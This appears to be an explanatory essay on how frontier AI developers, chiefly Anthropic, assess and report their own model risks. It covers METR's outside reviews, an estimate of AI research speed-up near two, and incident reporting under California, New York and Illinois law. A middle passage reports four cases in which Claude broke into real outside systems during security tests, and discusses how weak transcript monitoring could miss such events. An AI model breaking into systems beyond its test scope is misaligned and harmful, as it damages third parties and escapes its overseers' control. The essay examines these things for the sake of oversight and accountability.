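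Anthropic warned that productivity is hard to measure and cited METR's trial, in which programmers felt faster while AI slowed them down. As a second measure, it reported that its engineers merged 67 percent more code changes per day after adopting Claude Code, which it thought roughly matched the survey. In 2026 it reported that its typical engineer was merging eight times as much code per day as in 2024, but called this "almost certainly an overstatement" of the true productivity gain, because lines of code measure quantity, not quality.

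These figures cover different periods, but they show how much choice a developer has in reporting AI speed-up. It could truthfully report either "50 percent more productive" or "eight times as much code."

Anthropic also relied partly on an internal survey of employees who used Claude Opus 4.6 when it argued, in its February 2026 Risk Report, that the risk of a catastrophe from the model automating research and development was very low. METR (2026) reviewed the argument in May and concluded that the survey provided little evidence about the risk because the sample was too small, the answer options were too coarse, the framing was poor, and people find such questions hard to answer accurately. Anthropic had also counted one missing response as negative.

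A single answer matters in a small survey. If 15 randomly chosen employees all say that a model can't do a researcher's job, the share of similar employees who think it can might still be as high as 18 percent. Employees' opinions are also only a rough guide to what the model can do.

The likely direction of the error also depends on the question. If employees overestimate how much AI speeds them up, as the programmers in METR's study did, the model will look more dangerous than it is, and a cautious reviewer can accept that error. But low answers support the argument that a model *can't* automate research, and employees may give low answers because they think highly of their own work or want the model to be released.

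METR would probably have disagreed with Anthropic's conclusion if it had relied only on the report. It agreed because of later evidence, including its own tests and the lack of public reports that Opus 4.6 had automated any key field. The lack of public reports is reasonable evidence, but it exists only because the model had already been out for a while, so it couldn't have helped anybody decide whether to release the model.

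### What METR saw in the unpublished risk report

In its next report, in August 2026, Anthropic raised its rating of the risk from misaligned models in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low". (A misaligned model pursues aims that its developer didn't intend.) A company that only wanted to look safe probably wouldn't have raised the rating.

The rating rests on eight claims, most of which are estimates in words. Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) calls it "unlikely" that the models have strong hidden abilities and "very unlikely" that they have severe, pervasive misalignment nobody has noticed. Such estimates are hard to check and even harder to combine. For example, if harm requires two independent failures that are each "unlikely", the combined risk is 0.25 percent if the word means 5 percent, but 4 percent, or 16 times as high, if it means 20 percent. Two readers could therefore accept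 every claim and still disagree about whether to release the model.

Three METR researchers reviewed this part of the report in October (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*). Their best guess was that the risk was indeed low, but mainly because the models weren't yet capable enough to do great harm. They gave less credit to Anthropic's safeguards or its training. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment" and weren't confident that Anthropic's methods would detect a higher risk if there were one.

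The researchers read the internal version of the report, which contains examples that the public version leaves out. Those examples led them to think that Anthropic's monitoring of its models was weaker than the public evidence suggested. Even a little more access therefore changed their view of a safeguard, though not of the overall risk. They had no access to the underlying data, and they describe their review as relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed the review or removed any part of it, but it removed nothing and prompted only minor wording changes.

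An argument that rests on a model's limited capabilities gets weaker as models improve. It also requires someone to measure those limits, which is becoming difficult. In June, METR (2026) tested Claude Mythos 5 on 38 of its hardest software tasks, hoping to establish quickly what the model couldn't do. Mythos 5 solved some that no public model had solved in METR's tests, and METR couldn't set an upper bound on its abilities. METR still judged that the model probably couldn't fully and reliably automate research projects lasting several weeks. That judgment rested partly on a small amount of further evidence from Anthropic, so the outside check of Anthropic's capability claims depended in part on the company itself. METR said a better assessment would require more time, more tests and more information from the developer.

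### A speed-up of just under two

METR soon got much more information. The equivalent of about two and a half full-time METR staff worked at Anthropic for eleven weeks, ending in late October. They interviewed about 15 employees and examined internal data on test scores, computing power and staffing. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR took no payment but accepted free use of Anthropic's models for the work.

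The researchers estimated how fast Anthropic's models were improving on a company index that combines many benchmarks (standard tests of ability) into one scale. Since October 2025, scores had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95 percent interval from 1.5 to 2.8. When METR included models from other developers, the estimate fell to 1.4.

METR considered two explanations for the gap. Anthropic's models may be less tuned to do well on benchmarks than those of its competitors, or Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low. A made-up example with two periods of equal length shows how much the second could matter:

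| | True score | Recorded score |
|---|---|---|
| Start of first period | 130 | 130 |
| End of first period | 150 | 145 |
| End of second period | 170 | 170 |
| Gain in first period | 20 | 15 |
| Gain in second period | 20 | 25 |

The true scores rise at a steady pace, but one score in the middle was recorded five points too low, so progress appears to speed up by two thirds. This can happen without anyone inflating a number, and an outsider who received only the growth rate couldn't find the mistake.

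METR's estimate also ranged from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on other choices in the analysis. Lorica (2026) points out in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* that much of the evidence comes from tasks with clear answers. It may therefore not apply to messier work. Headlines leave out most of these caveats. For example, AP (2026) reported that Anthropic was developing its systems around twice as quickly as a year before.

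Anthropic had already estimated in a public report in August that AI had sped up its research by less than double ("not yet by a factor of 2"). The estimate in the unpublished version that METR read was less certain, according to *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026). The central estimate there was just below two, and Anthropic suspected that even this was too high, but added that the true figure could plausibly be above two. METR calculated a speed-up of 1.97 from one of the leading indicators in the private report, and suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative than "less than two".

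Both descriptions are accurate, and the difference between 1.97 and 2 is far smaller than the error in either. The choice between them matters when a rule has a cutoff. If a company has to add safeguards once AI doubles the speed of its research, "not yet by a factor of 2" means it doesn't have to act, and "roughly two, give or take a half" means it probably should. A developer that wants to avoid adding safeguards will prefer the first description.

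In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agrees that the catastrophic risk from the models Anthropic had on July 15 was low. But it disagrees with Anthropic about whether those models had already crossed the threshold Anthropic had set as an early warning, and thinks it plausible that they had.

The public can't check who is right. Anthropic had the right to redact non-public information, and it removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative. METR could freely report its main conclusions, disclose the redactions and list the kinds of evidence it couldn't discuss. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) says that much of the redacted evidence could plausibly mean more than one thing. A second reviewer might therefore have read it differently.

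### When Claude checks Claude

Developers also increasingly use their own models to produce the evidence. In a section of Anthropic's August report, Claude reviews the company's assessment of the risk from Claude.

There is some reason to worry that a model reviewing its own developer's report would favor that developer, since Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues found that models trust an answer more when it appears as their own. The models that scored answers for Finke and Casper didn't favor their own makers, but they were judging blind. Blinding is the simplest protection against favoritism, and it isn't available when Claude reviews a report about Claude, because Claude will know which company the report concerns.

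Developers also use models to search for incidents. In July 2026 Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude had broken into real outside systems during security tests. It found them by having an AI agent search roughly 141,000 transcripts (records of what a model did). Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) explains that the search missed another set of transcripts in which the model had internet access. Employees discovered the omission in August while gathering transcripts for METR, an outside reviewer, and the missed set contained a fourth break-in.

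Anthropic then scanned about 481 million transcripts for signs of internet access and had Claude review the 9.2 million that the scan flagged. Claude found the four known incidents again and nothing else as serious. People couldn't have reviewed that many transcripts, since at five minutes each they would take one reader nearly 400 working years.

Finding four out of four incidents is weaker evidence of a reliable search than it sounds, because a search that catches only 47 percent of such incidents would still find all four about one time in twenty. The four were also alike, since they all happened in tests that the same outside company had built, so the result is even weaker evidence that the search would catch unfamiliar kinds of incident.

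Reading a random sample of the transcripts that Claude cleared wouldn't help much with events this rare. If a reviewer read 3,000 of them and found nothing, the 9.2 million could still include about 9,000 incidents. Planting transcripts of invented break-ins and counting how many Claude reports would be more useful. With 100 planted cases of different kinds, a reviewer would learn roughly what share the search misses and which kinds it misses most. Somebody outside the company should write the planted cases, because its own employees will tend to think of incidents they already know how to find.

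### What three state laws require

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, deals mainly with publication. According to the California Legislature's analysis, large developers must publish a safety framework and transparency reports, and report critical safety incidents to the state's emergency office. The law also protects employees who report violations. A California Assembly committee described the bill as taking "a very light-touch approach" after the governor vetoed a broader one. *California SB 53* (2025) states that lawmakers want more transparency but that safety will depend in part on the developers.

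SB 53 doesn't require anyone to recalculate a developer's figures, but it forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk unless they were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban covers a company that knows its risk estimate is wrong, but not one that surveyed too few employees, and it would be difficult to apply to a statement like "not yet by a factor of 2".

New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on January 1, 2027, also requires safety frameworks and incident reports. Developers must report a critical incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (2026). The law firm Morrison Foerster writes in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) that Illinois is the first state to require annual independent audits of large developers, starting in 2028.

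| Law | What the developer must do | Does an outsider test the numbers? |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Publish a framework and reports, report incidents | No |
| New York RAISE Act | Publish a framework, report incidents | No |
| Illinois SB 315 | Undergo an independent audit every year from 2028 | Depends on what the audit covers |

If a company's framework calls for a survey, an Illinois auditor who checks only whether the company followed that framework could approve a survey of 15 people. Testing the company's reported number would require repeating the survey with a larger sample or rerunning the benchmark.

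The company also writes the framework it must follow. Nathan Calvin, a critic of Anthropic whose complaints Mowshowitz reproduces, objects that the company's "frontier compliance framework" contains nothing binding about how it uses models internally. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, defends the framework as necessary for flexibility and says Anthropic argued for a stronger SB 53 than the one that passed. Still, the problem resembles the one with Fin, where the company that bills for resolutions also defines "resolved". A developer can fully comply with a framework that leaves out internal use, where its most capable models do most of their work.

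Incident reports pose a different problem, because a developer can make its count look good by not searching. Anthropic would have had three break-ins to disclose instead of four if it had stopped after its first search. A regulator who compares companies by the number of incidents they report may penalize the one with the best monitoring. The regulator would need to know how many transcripts each company searched and how many planted incidents the search caught.

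The fines are also small. New York's law applies to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, or about $1.4 million a day, and the maximum fine for a first violation is $1 million. If a false report has a one in ten chance of being discovered, that fine deters it only when the developer would gain less than $100,000 from it. Lost customers and damaged reputations may matter far more, but they also depend on someone discovering the false report.

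Publication still has some value without a test. It records what a company said and when, so readers can now compare the August statement about a factor of two with METR's 1.97. The protection for employees may be more useful than the reports themselves, since employees are often the only people who have seen both the public number and the private one.

### Why developers assess themselves

Developers have good reason to produce these numbers themselves, because they have the unreleased models, the logs and the people who know what the tests measure. Outside reviewers have less access. After eleven weeks inside Anthropic, METR still didn't have unrestricted access to the company's systems.

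Developers' own assessments are also faster than outside reviews. The two METR reviews of the August report appeared 14 and 16 weeks after July 15, the date of the models they covered. If every release had to wait that long, developers would have a strong reason to give reviewers less to read. A regulator could instead let developers release models based on their own assessments and have an outsider check those assessments afterwards, but then mistakes would be found only when the model is already in use.

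The third reason is confidentiality. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) explains that some of the company's safety information could help malicious actors, and that some, such as details of computing power and training, is commercially sensitive. Anthropic said its redactions of METR's assessment were meant to remove information that could speed up other AI developers. That is a legitimate concern for safety as well as for business, since helping competitors move faster would leave everyone less time for safety work. But a company could give the same reason for hiding almost any embarrassing number, and a reader can't tell from a redacted page whether that reason is the real one.

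Anthropic's answer is to show evaluators the evidence and let them publish their conclusions. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that by October six METR employees had company equipment and workspace in Anthropic's offices. Anthropic says that evaluators need expertise and independence, and shouldn't own shares in the company or depend on it financially. METR meets that standard better than the auditors in Gujarat, whose income came from the factories they inspected. But Anthropic still chose its evaluator and set the terms of access, and it might not admit a less welcome reviewer.

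The public knows most about the weaknesses in Anthropic's numbers because Anthropic let METR examine them repeatedly, so they aren't necessarily worse than its competitors' numbers. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), a pilot assessment earlier in the year, also included Google, Meta and OpenAI. If regulators trust Anthropic less than companies that showed nothing, other developers will learn to keep reviewers out. Requiring the same access from all developers would remove that penalty. Irene Solaiman, head of policy at the AI company Hugging Face, says evaluators also need expertise and tests that others can repeat. A second team could then rerun a benchmark and compare the scores, even if neither team was allowed to publish the data.
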